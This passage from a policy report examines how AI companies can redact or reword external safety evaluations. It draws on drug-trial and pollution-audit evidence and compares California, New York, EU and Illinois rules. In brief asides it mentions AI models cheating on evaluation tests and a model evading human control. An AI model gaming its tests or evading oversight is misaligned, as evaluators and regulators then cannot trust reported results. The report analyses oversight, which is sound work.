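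The letter also contains some evidence in OpenAI's favour. Korbak saw the Hugging Face investigation up close, including how OpenAI's comments led the investigators to change their report's emphasis and tone. If he had considered those changes improper, a letter about the independence of external evaluators would have been a natural place to say so. Instead, he and his colleagues called the investigation one of their proudest achievements. But they were involved in it, which gives them a reason to remember it kindly, and they were asking the company to continue such work.

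### How much silence proves

An insider who complains publicly is unlikely to be typical. Employees who believe their company treats findings fairly have little reason to write about it, and those who leave angry may interpret an ordinary edit as censorship. Public accounts can also leave out real problems, because someone who still works for the company, owns its shares or hopes to work elsewhere in a small industry has good reasons to say nothing. Whistleblower laws protect some disclosures, but an employee may not be sure whether they cover reporting a softened sentence in a system card.

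Suppose five employees at the invented company saw the testers' original phrase, "probably above the threshold", and knew that an executive had replaced it. If each had a 5 percent chance of ever revealing this, and they decided independently, there would be about a 77 percent chance that nobody spoke. The lack of a whistleblower is therefore very weak evidence that any single report was left unaltered.

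If the company altered ten reports and five different employees knew about each change, the chance that all of them would stay silent would fall to about 8 percent. On those assumptions, years without a detailed allegation would be some evidence that blatant changes were uncommon. But employees who have signed the same contract or watched the same colleagues lose their jobs do not decide independently whether to speak out, so the evidence is weaker than the calculation suggests.

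The accounts also differ in how easily they can be checked. Reuters had a draft to compare with Google's published paper, and Vox had OpenAI's exit documents. The Senate had Meta's internal guidance and testimony from people who had done the research. Nobody has published an AI company's draft system card with evidence that an executive weakened its findings, so the most serious allegation about AI safety reports remains unproven. The people who could best support or refute it may not be free to share the drafts.

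## Measured effects of sponsor control in drug trials and pollution audits

No known controlled study has measured how editing changes AI safety findings. Such a study would need both the evaluators' drafts and the published versions of many reports, and hardly any drafts are public. The best measurements come from other fields where the party being tested pays for the test or controls the report. Drug companies sponsor trials of their own drugs, and factories often hire the auditors who check their pollution. In both fields, researchers have compared the reports with a more reliable record of the same facts.

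### Who may publish a drug trial

A company that tests a drug on patients usually works with doctors at hospitals and universities, who may later write up the results for a medical journal. Before the trial starts, an ethics committee approves the protocol, which sets out how the trial will run and often what the doctors may publish.

Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2006) read the protocols of 44 industry-initiated trials that Danish committees had approved in 1994 and 1995, and reported the results in a letter to the journal JAMA and in a Danish version, *Begraensninger i publikationsrettighederne i industriinitierede kliniske forsøg*. Forty of the 44 protocols limited publication in some way. In 22 of them, the company owned the data or had to approve the manuscript, and the other 18 had different constraints. In 16 trials the company could see the results as they accumulated, and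 in 16 others it could stop the trial at any time for any reason, a power similar to an AI company's exit clause.

Gøtzsche and colleagues wrote that none of the published trial reports mentioned these facts. *Industry attack on academics* (Gornall, 2009) says that one report did disclose the company's access to accumulating data. It also says that a national drug industry body publicly attacked the study and formally accused the researchers of misconduct.

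Later studies found a similar pattern. In a second Danish sample, from 2004, 41 of 44 protocols limited publication. The company owned the data or had to approve the manuscript in 61 percent of them, up from 50 percent a decade earlier, according to the blog post *Evidence About How Commercial Firms Control the Research They "Sponsor"* (2006). Kasenda and colleagues (2016), in *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights*, studied a much larger sample of protocols from the early 2000s. Of those that mentioned a publication agreement, 86 percent gave the company the right to reject or at least review manuscripts. That figure combines the right to veto a manuscript with the much weaker right to read a draft.

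Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues (2021), in *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, examined 42 Danish trials approved in 2012 and 2013. Publication limits applied in 29 of the 32 trials fully sponsored by industry, but in only one of the ten where a company just contributed money, staff or supplies. The company could delay publication in 21 of the 42 trials. In 13, the researchers had to comply with the company's comments on their manuscript, which comes close to giving it editorial control. Paludan-Müller and colleagues had to sign confidentiality agreements to see the documents, so they could not share their detailed data.

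Institutions can refuse such terms. Kasenda and colleagues cite a 2004 survey in which about 85 percent of 107 American medical schools said they would not let a sponsor revise manuscripts or decide whether to publish. A company that wanted those powers could still go to one of the other 15 percent. AI companies can similarly choose an evaluator that doesn't insist on publishing freely.

These studies count the powers that companies held, not how often they used them.

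### What happened to 74 antidepressant trials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a company that wants to sell a drug to register every trial it intends to rely on. The company must specify in advance which measure of success counts and how it will analyse the data. It later submits the raw data, and FDA statisticians run their own analysis. The FDA therefore has a record of a failed trial even if no journal publishes it.

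Turner, Matthews and colleagues compared this record with articles in medical journals in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008). They searched for an article on each of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, which included 12,564 patients.

The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, meaning that the drug clearly beat a placebo on the measure chosen in advance, 24 negative, and 12 questionable. Journals published all but one of the positive trials. Of the other 36, 22 were not published, 11 were published as if they were positive, and only three were published in a way that matched the FDA's judgment. A doctor who read all 51 articles would therefore have seen 48 positive results.

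| Trials | Source of the results | Positive | Share positive | Average effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 74 | FDA | 38 | 51% | 0.31 |
| The 51 that journals published | FDA | 37 | 73% | 0.37 |
| The 51 that journals published | Journal articles | 48 | 94% | 0.41 |

The top two rows both use the FDA's results, so the difference between them comes from selection alone. Leaving out 23 trials, 22 of them unsuccessful, raises the figure from 51 to 73 percent without changing a word or a number in the rest. The bottom two rows cover the same trials, so the further rise to 94 percent comes from how the articles presented them. Selection and presentation each added between 21 and 22 percentage points.

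The last column shows how much better patients did on the drug than on the placebo, measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how much patients vary. By convention 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. In the FDA's data, the published trials had an average effect of 0.37 and the unpublished ones 0.15. There were 9,115 patients in the published trials and 3,449 in the others, so a simple average weighted by patients is:

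(9,115 × 0.37 + 3,449 × 0.15) ÷ 12,564 = 0.31

This matches the overall figure that Turner and colleagues calculated with a more elaborate method. Leaving out the weaker trials raised the apparent effect from 0.31 to 0.37, and the way the rest were presented raised it further, to 0.41. The total increase is about 32 percent, and roughly three-fifths of it came from leaving out trials.

Even the articles that recast the 11 trials did so mainly by omission. In each trial, the drug had failed on the measure chosen in advance, and the article highlighted a different, favourable result as if it were the main one. Nine articles left out the failed result, and two gave it less prominence.

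When Turner and colleagues combined the trials of each drug, all 12 drugs beat the placebo, but by a smaller margin than the journal articles reported. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies and authors had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. Their figures therefore measure the combined effect of decisions by companies, authors and journals, not the effect of company vetoes alone.

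Turner and colleagues did not count articles that covered several trials at once, so some of the trials they called unpublished had appeared in print. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them*, a later analysis of the same 74 trials, found that 32 had no article of their own, but only nine of these were completely unpublished. The other 23 appeared in articles that pooled several trials. The pooled articles gave individual results on the original question for only 22 percent of the trials that appeared nowhere else. A system card that reports one average score for a group of safety tests could hide a bad result in the same way.

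A negative result can also be published in a misleading way. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments* covers 105 antidepressant trials, including these 74. Only 15 of the negative trials were published as negative, and in five of those the abstract, or opening summary, still concluded that the drug was effective. Busy doctors often read only the abstract, just as the board member in the invented case reads only the briefing.

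Suppose the invented company ran 20 safety evaluations, ten with reassuring results and ten with worrying ones, and reported them in the same pattern as the antidepressant trials. Rounded to whole numbers, it would publish all ten reassuring results. Of the worrying ones, it would leave six unpublished, present three as reassuring and report one as worrying. The public would see 14 reports, 13 of them reassuring, and ten of those 13 would be accurate. There is no evidence that AI companies select results at these rates, but the example shows why checking each published report for accuracy would not be enough.

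### Improvement after 2008

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. They found 30 trials, half of which the FDA had judged positive. Journals reported all 15 positive trials as positive and accurately reported seven of the other 15, or 47 percent, compared with 11 percent for the older drugs. (The 2022 paper bases the 11 percent on four of 37 trials, while the 2008 paper counts three of 36.) The journals inflated the average effect by 0.05, half as much as for the older drugs, and by almost nothing when the researchers counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved.

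In one of the remaining cases, an article obscured a result without leaving it out. Two trials of the drug desvenlafaxine had each failed. The company's researchers published them together, used a different method of handling patients who dropped out, and got a positive result, which they put in the abstract. The article did not report the two failures until the fifth page of its results section.

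Between the two groups of drugs, medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, and a 2007 law made registration compulsory for many trials. Turner and colleagues think these changes played a major part in the improvement. They also mention lawsuits and publicity about antidepressants, which might have produced much of the improvement even without registration. The sample is small, and the law was weakly enforced, with more than $5 billion in accrued fines uncollected. The improvement is therefore encouraging evidence that registration works, but not proof.

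### The Gujarat experiment

The antidepressant studies can't show how companies would have behaved under different rules, because nobody assigned the rules at random. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned the rules for pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required its most polluting plants to hire a certified auditor. The auditor measured pollution at the plant three times a year and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. The rules included safeguards, such as a limit of three years in a row with the same plant and loss of certification for false reports, but the plant chose and paid the auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At that price, some auditors were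 probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants. About half kept the existing system, and the rest got a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
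- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system so the researchers could compare the two groups.

Under the old system, auditors reported about 85 percent of readings as within the legal limits, but only about 56 percent of the repeat readings were, so 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent.

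Many of the false readings fell just under the limit. Under the old system, 73 percent of auditors' readings for particles in smoke were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the repeat readings. A plant that narrowly complies attracts less attention than one that looks suspiciously clean. The researchers could see this clustering only because they had readings from many plants. A single estimate just below a threshold, such as the 1.97 that METR derived from Anthropic's figures, is not evidence of manipulation, because true values sometimes fall there.

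Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. The improvement therefore did not depend on replacing auditors with more honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, though the researchers had reasons to think those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

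The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution. The regulator rarely imposed its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, on plants slightly over the limit, but often imposed them on plants at more than ten times the limit. More honest reports changed behaviour where a plant had good reason to fear a penalty from the regulator. An AI company might respond much less to an honest report if the evaluator could not send it to anyone able to impose a penalty.

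Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as one package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomize it separately. They also argue that the parts depend on each other, because if a plant can still choose its auditor, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even when a central pool pays. The experiment is good evidence for combining the changes, but much weaker evidence for using pooled funding alone for AI evaluators.

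METR's position at Anthropic differs from both systems. Anthropic doesn't pay METR but can stop inviting it in, whereas a Gujarat plant under the new system could not replace its auditor. Nobody routinely repeats a sample of METR's work.

In the experiment, auditors skewed their own readings before the reports reached the regulator. This is different from redaction, and far more serious than METR's decision to leave some unflattering claims out of its four-company report. The 29 percent figure shows how badly a market for audits can fail, but it is not a valid estimate for AI evaluators.

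### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei cited bank supervision as a precedent for embedded evaluators. American regulators have long placed examiners inside the largest banks, where they work near the staff they supervise. The table compares the examiners' position with METR's at Anthropic.

| | Resident bank examiner | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Source of access | Law | Agreement with the company |
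| If the institution refuses a request | The regulator can compel it to comply | METR can report the refusal, subject to redaction |
| Who receives the full findings | The regulator and the bank | Anthropic and METR |
| What the public sees | Little, apart from most formal enforcement orders | METR's report, after Anthropic's redactions |
| Power to force a change | The regulator can issue orders and fines | None |

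The comparison holds for daily work. An examiner or evaluator on site can learn how an institution operates, follow up on vague answers and notice problems that no formal document mentions. Both also risk becoming too sympathetic to the people they see every day.

The comparison with bank examiners fails on authority, because an examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change. Gyges adds a comparison with accountants, arguing that METR would probably have to recuse itself from evaluating Anthropic if it had to meet the legal independence standard for audits.

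The public learns much more from METR about Anthropic than from an examiner about a bank, because regulators normally keep examination reports and bank ratings secret. They do so partly because a bad rating could make depositors withdraw their money and cause the failure that the examiners were trying to prevent. This secrecy is easier to accept because someone with the power to act has read the full report.

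When Anthropic redacts evidence from METR's public report, no regulator automatically receives the missing part. An AI company that cited bank supervision as a reason to keep findings confidential would be claiming the same secrecy without the supervisory authority that justifies it. Bank supervision is a better precedent for giving unredacted findings to a public body than for letting a company decide what outsiders may read.

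### How far the evidence applies to AI

The drug and pollution studies apply to AI most directly in what they show about incentives. Like the sponsors in those studies, AI companies have money at stake in the results, choose most of their evaluators and decide much of what reaches the public. Selective reporting requires no special technology, and omitting unfavorable results skews the overall record in the same way for 20 safety evaluations as for 74 drug trials.

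AI companies have been more open than the drug companies about the sponsor's powers. Hardly any of the Danish trial reports disclosed those powers, whereas METR disclosed Anthropic's redaction rights at the top of its November assessment. Readers of that assessment therefore know to be careful, unlike a doctor who read 48 positive articles about antidepressants with no such warning.

Secrecy is also easier to justify for AI evaluations than for drug trials, because some AI findings could help someone make a weapon, while the results of a failed antidepressant trial could not. Requiring companies to publish every result in full would therefore be reasonable for drugs but reckless for some AI evaluations. Even so, the danger rarely justifies withholding that a test took place or whether its result was worrying.

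AI models also change much faster than drugs. An antidepressant stays the same for decades, so an article that appears three years late can still help patients. A safety finding that late would probably concern a model the company had already replaced. These rapid changes also make tests harder to repeat, because a second evaluator needs the same version of the model, with the same tools and safeguards. If the company keeps that version and provides it, repeating the test could be easier than repeating a pollution audit in Gujarat, where a plant's emissions could change from week to week.

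The hardest part of drug trial oversight to copy in AI evaluation is keeping to a measure of success chosen in advance. The FDA could hold companies to the measure they had chosen because the ways of measuring depression were fairly settled. An AI evaluator may find halfway through that the model is cheating on the planned test, or that the test has become too easy, which would be an honest reason to switch. A changed measure, if disclosed, is therefore weaker evidence of spin in an AI report than in a drug trial.

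Repeat checks have the same difficulty. In Gujarat, a second reading from the same chimney fairly tested the first because both teams used standard instruments and procedures. But METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR counted cheating, so two careful evaluators could reach opposite conclusions from the same results. A bonus for agreeing might only encourage them to make the same mistakes.

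## Laws on redaction, audits and truthful reporting

As of December 2026, few laws limit what an AI company may cut from a safety document. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Alston & Bird (2026). New York and Illinois have passed laws with almost the same wording on redaction, and both take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models since August 2026. These laws mostly regulate documents that companies write about themselves.

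### California's SB 53

SB 53 covers frontier developers, companies that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Its main duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a report, which can be a system card. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and disclose how far third-party evaluators were involved.

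The company doesn't have to publish what those evaluators wrote. In the hypothetical case of the network-intrusion tests, the company could largely meet the requirement on evaluators by writing "An external evaluator tested the model before release", but it would still have to summarise the results of the assessments it made under its own safety framework.

Under SB 53, a developer may redact documents it publishes to comply with the law, but only where necessary to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the redacted information for five years. These grounds are narrower than those for METR's November assessment, from which Anthropic could remove "any non-public information". SB 53 did not limit those redactions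 because METR published the assessment itself.

The rule also doesn't require a company to disclose that it reworded a finding or left a detail out of a summary, because neither change is a redaction. Companies must keep redacted passages for five years, but not earlier drafts. The invented company could replace "probably above the threshold" with "statistically consistent with a capability below the threshold" and delete the testers' version the same day without breaking the retention rule.

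SB 53 deals with rewording separately, by banning frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or about their management of that risk. The ban could cover a blog post or an interview, because it is not limited to the documents that the law requires. Even a true statement can violate it if it misleads. The ban does not apply to statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

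That exception would make most disputes over emphasis hard to win. The invented sentence is accurate, and a statistician could defend it, so California's attorney general would need evidence that the company knew its testers disagreed. The best evidence would be the draft, but the company was free to delete it. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" would be even harder to challenge, since it matched the company's best guess and came with a warning. The ban is more useful against plain falsehoods, such as a claim that testers found no problem when they had found one.

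SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime largely on its own, or evading human control. A misleading claim about a chatbot's effects on teenagers would fall outside the ban, though ordinary consumer protection law might cover it.

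Under California's SB 53, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The company writes the summary, and the public can't obtain it through a records request. The law doesn't expressly give any official the right to read the full assessment or the unredacted version of a published document. The attorney general could presumably demand both in a lawsuit but would first need a reason to sue.

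### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), repeats California's rules on redaction and misleading statements almost word for word, so it has the same gaps.

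The main differences from California's law concern the regulator. Under the amending bill, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, companies report to an office within the state's Department of Financial Services. In both states the company writes its own summaries on internal use, but in New York it needs the office's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule for them, whereas in California it only has to give written notice. The New York office can also pass these summaries to other government bodies.

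### The EU's code of practice

The European Union is the only one of these jurisdictions where a regulator is supposed to routinely receive a company's full risk assessment. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with weapons or a loss of human control. Most of the detail is in an optional code of practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company can show in other ways that it complies with the Act.

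Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a company gives the Commission's AI Office a model report by the time it puts a model on the European market. The report covers the model's risks, the evidence about them and the company's reasons for releasing the model. The company may redact the version it gives the AI Office only if national security law requires it to.

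The public gets much less. A company publishes a summary of the model report if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it can remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the full process.

An EU official reading the invented company's model report would see the 40 percent figure if the company had included it. But a ban on redaction doesn't stop a company from writing a selective report, so the official also needs another account of the same model.

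Companies that sign the Code must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models. According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a company is exempt if the model has already proved comparably safe, or if the company can't secure suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. Companies should give evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's written reasoning and versions with the fewest safeguards. The evaluators must follow strict security and confidentiality protocols. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) object in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice.

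Companies also include any available reports from these evaluators in the model report, as far as confidentiality obligations allow and while leaving the evaluators in control of publishing their findings. This is the closest any rule now in force comes to protecting an evaluator's own words, and it lets the AI Office compare the evaluator's account with the company's.

The Code's weak point is that it does not override contracts that let a company approve or cut an evaluator's report before the report becomes "available". It also gives evaluators no separate right to send their findings to the AI Office. OpenAI's 2025 terms required the company's written approval for publication, so an evaluator working under them would have gained little from the Code unless OpenAI chose to pass the report on.

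### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires an outside check.

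The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an audit of compliance. The auditor doesn't have to retest the model, but checks compliance with a section that includes a redaction rule and a ban on misleading statements, both nearly identical to California's. The auditor can read the unredacted versions of everything the company published under the Act, and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit.

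An auditor of the invented company could therefore ask for the testers' draft, compare it with the system card and conclude that the card was misleading. California and New York have no routine check of this kind. The auditor's finding would depend on whether the company had kept the draft and on how the auditor understood the job. Auditors only have to report whether the company "substantially complied" and describe "material deviations", so one who considered the rewording minor could leave it out.

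The auditor's report must also assess the company's internal controls and describe the auditor's methods, staff and conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it to certify the results.

The company then controls what happens to the report. Within 30 days it must publish a high-level summary and a copy of the report "with appropriate redactions", and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It keeps the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

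Officials can request access to the report, but the Act subjects that access to the same redactions. Another section exempts "any unredacted version" in the state's possession from public records requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to obtain one. The Act does not provide a way to do so, although a court might order the company to hand one over during a lawsuit.

The Act protects the auditor's wording better than it protects the evidence. A company must publish a copy of the auditor's text, so it can't replace "misleading" with "could be clearer". But it can remove a passage on the same grounds as in California if it describes and justifies the cut. The Act gives the auditor no right to contest a cut or publish a materiality statement, and the company may impose confidentiality requirements that could keep the auditor from commenting at all. The Act also doesn't require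 the auditor to write or approve the summary, which is the part most people will read.

METR's agreement with Anthropic therefore gives it stronger publication rights than Illinois law will give an auditor. The Illinois auditor's advantage is that a company can't opt out of the audit.

The Act still lets a company choose and pay its auditor, as polluting plants did under Gujarat's old system, so the company can decline to hire or keep a particular one. The Act prohibits the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and prohibits payment that depends on the results, but it lacks even Gujarat's limit on consecutive years with the same auditor.

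### The rules side by side

The table compares the main rules in December 2026. A dash means there is no confirmed rule.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | In force; following the Code is optional | Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Who receives reports | The public; Office of Emergency Services | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office; the public in summary | The public; emergency management agency; attorney general for audits |
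| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Same as California | For the AI Office, national security law only; for the public, safeguards and sensitive commercial information | Same as California |
| Must the company explain a cut? | Yes, as far as secrecy allows | Yes, as far as secrecy allows | — | Yes, as far as secrecy allows |
| Who keeps the full version | The company, for five years | The company, for five years | The company and the AI Office | The company, for five years; longer for audit reports |
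| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The state fines are small for companies of this size. A large developer has revenue above $500 million, so a first fine of $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of its annual revenue. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, that fine would be 0.01 percent, while the largest possible EU fine would be $300 million, or 3 percent.

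If a court found that a company had misled the public about a possible catastrophe, the company might lose far more in customers and reputation than in fines. But only the state attorneys general can enforce the three American laws, and each has many other companies to watch. Customers and investors who relied on a misleading system card can't sue under any of these laws.

### Protection for employees who report a violation

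Since officials mostly see what companies choose to send them, they may need an employee to tell them that a report is misleading. California and Illinois protect "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not use a contract to stop them from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, and it may not retaliate if they do. In Illinois they can also report to the emergency management agency.

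These protections make the ban on misleading statements more useful. A tester at the invented company who had reasonable cause to believe the rewritten sentence broke the law could take the original to the attorney general, even after signing a confidentiality agreement. The tester would not have to prove the model was dangerous.

The protected channels don't include journalists or external evaluators, so an employee who told METR about the change would need other legal protection. A press officer who helped soften the sentence probably wouldn't count as a covered employee, though general whistleblower laws might apply. An external evaluator who lost access after complaining would probably have no claim under these provisions, because they protect employees.

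Large developers in both states must also run an anonymous internal reporting process, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. If an employee accuses an officer or director, the company does not have to share the report with that person. The board can therefore learn of an altered finding without relying on the executives who approved it. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the Illinois process as going beyond California's, but SB 53 contains the same requirements.

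California gives whistleblowers stronger protection in court. If an employee shows that reporting probably contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. The Illinois Act's own section on whistleblowers has neither rule.

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, so staff in New York must rely on other laws. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, could fill part of that gap by prohibiting retaliation against people who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations of federal law.

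The AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. An employee who told the AI Office that a model report had left out a test could therefore claim protection.

### State schemes for designated evaluators

On 9 September 2026 California enacted SB 813, which creates a legal status for independent verification organizations (CalMatters' *SB 813*, 2026, has the bill's history). The state's Government Operations Agency will designate organizations that can show expertise, independence and documented methods. Companies do not have to hire one, as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* notes. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to join a state registry by 2029. The registry will have standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

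A company can learn from these schemes which evaluators the state considers competent. But both published descriptions place the duties on the evaluator, and neither mentions a limit on what a company may cut from the evaluator's report. A state-designated evaluator could still sign a contract that gives the company the right to approve the report. The designation might help an evaluator refuse such a contract if the state treated signing one as evidence that the evaluator was not independent.

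Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May 2026, set up a pilot in which the state can select up to five organisations to assess AI systems against risk standards that it sets. A company that passes can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases, presumably meaning that it can use the result in its defence. This gives companies a reason to volunteer, but also a stronger reason to look for a lenient evaluator. The state's control over the standards and the list of evaluators should limit that danger, but the description of the pilot includes no protection for the evaluator's text.

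### A New York bill that would let the evaluator publish

None of the enacted laws compared in the table lets an external evaluator overrule a company's objection. The three state laws limit what a company may cut from its own documents, and Illinois applies the same limits to the auditor's report. The EU's Code does not override the evaluator's contract.

A pending New York bill, S10373, would require large developers to hire a third-party verifier every year to check whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it in May 2026, and it was still in a Senate committee, according to Smith Moses' *Require Outside AI Audits*, which reproduces the bill's text.

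The bill differs from the Illinois law in three ways that affect control over findings:

- The verifier, and not the company, would publish the summary of its report, within 60 days of finishing. The company would have to link to it.
- The verifier would assess whether the company's redactions met the legal grounds, and whether its statements about catastrophic risk to the public or to officials were inconsistent with the verifier's findings.
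- The state's AI office and the attorney general could inspect the unredacted report on request.

In the invented case, the verifier could publish a sentence such as "The company's description of the network-intrusion results is inconsistent with our findings" without asking the company to agree. The board member would then at least know to ask what the testers had found.

The verifier's summary still could not contain anything that would jeopardise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and the state would write regulations on what it had to include and could leave out. The public could not obtain the full report through a records request. The verifier would also check the company against the company's own framework, so a vague framework would be easier to satisfy. The bill partly addresses this by asking the verifier to point out where the framework needs more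 clarity and detail.

The company would still choose and pay its verifier. From 2029 it could hire only state-accredited verifiers, and the state could bar a verifier's staff from taking jobs at AI companies for a period after they left. The job restriction would address a motive that a ban on conditional payment doesn't, because evaluators who hope to work for a company later have a reason to avoid offending it now.

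### Federal proposals

Two federal proposals would create licensed evaluators. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by an organisation licensed through the Department of Commerce. The assessors would verify that the developer was reducing catastrophic risks.

The "Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026", a discussion draft from June, also provides for audits twice a year, with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the main licensing body. Nobody has formally introduced it, so it has even less legal standing than a bill.

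The June draft would protect evaluators from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. Evaluators could then write harsh reports with less fear that a company would sue. The immunity would also protect an evaluator who carelessly gave a dangerous model a good report, so it makes most sense alongside a licence that the government can revoke. The immunity would probably not cover an evaluator who deliberately published a passage that the company had lawfully redacted.

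The draft would also override some state laws on AI. If it overrode the rules on redaction, companies might no longer have to explain their redactions unless Congress wrote a similar duty into the federal law. *Key Institutional Considerations* describes the licensing, timing and liability rules in the two proposals but mentions no provision in either on who may redact or publish an assessment.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress. The same paper reports that, under the bill, the government would act only if an evaluation found that an AI model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". This test would make the wording of a finding far more important. An evaluator's choice between "imminent" and "plausible within a year" could decide whether officials had any power to intervene, and anyone who could edit that phrase would in effect share that power.

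### Industry's objections

Companies object to outside access mainly because evaluators may learn trade secrets or weaken security. While the EU's Code was in draft, industry lobbyists argued that "non-restrictive" access for external evaluators would go far beyond existing practice, in which companies admitted selected assessors under strict security and confidentiality terms. They also argued that reporting every six months would divert safety engineers to writing redundant documents.

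The complaint about paperwork has some merit when a model has hardly changed, but much less when a company releases several models a year, because it could release and withdraw a model between yearly audits. Requiring companies to report after major changes would address both problems, as long as companies were not the only ones deciding which changes were major.

The risk to trade secrets is greater when evaluators work inside a company, because they may come across sensitive information by accident. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated work, limiting what they can take off the premises and making them wait before joining a competitor. Under the Illinois Act, a company can similarly require auditors to read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.

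These measures address well the fear that an evaluator will leak confidential information. They don't justify giving the company control over the evaluator's conclusions, which can usually be published without revealing the confidential information behind them. Some conclusions are harder to separate from the evidence, as in METR's November assessment of Anthropic.

That is an argument for keeping some evidence from the public, but a much weaker one for keeping it from a regulator. Companies can reply that state offices suffer leaks and break-ins too, and that a central store of unredacted reports from every leading AI company would be an attractive target for spies. The New York bill sensibly addresses this by giving officials a right to inspect the full report, which they could do at the company's offices without the state holding a copy.

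## Proposals to protect evaluators' conclusions

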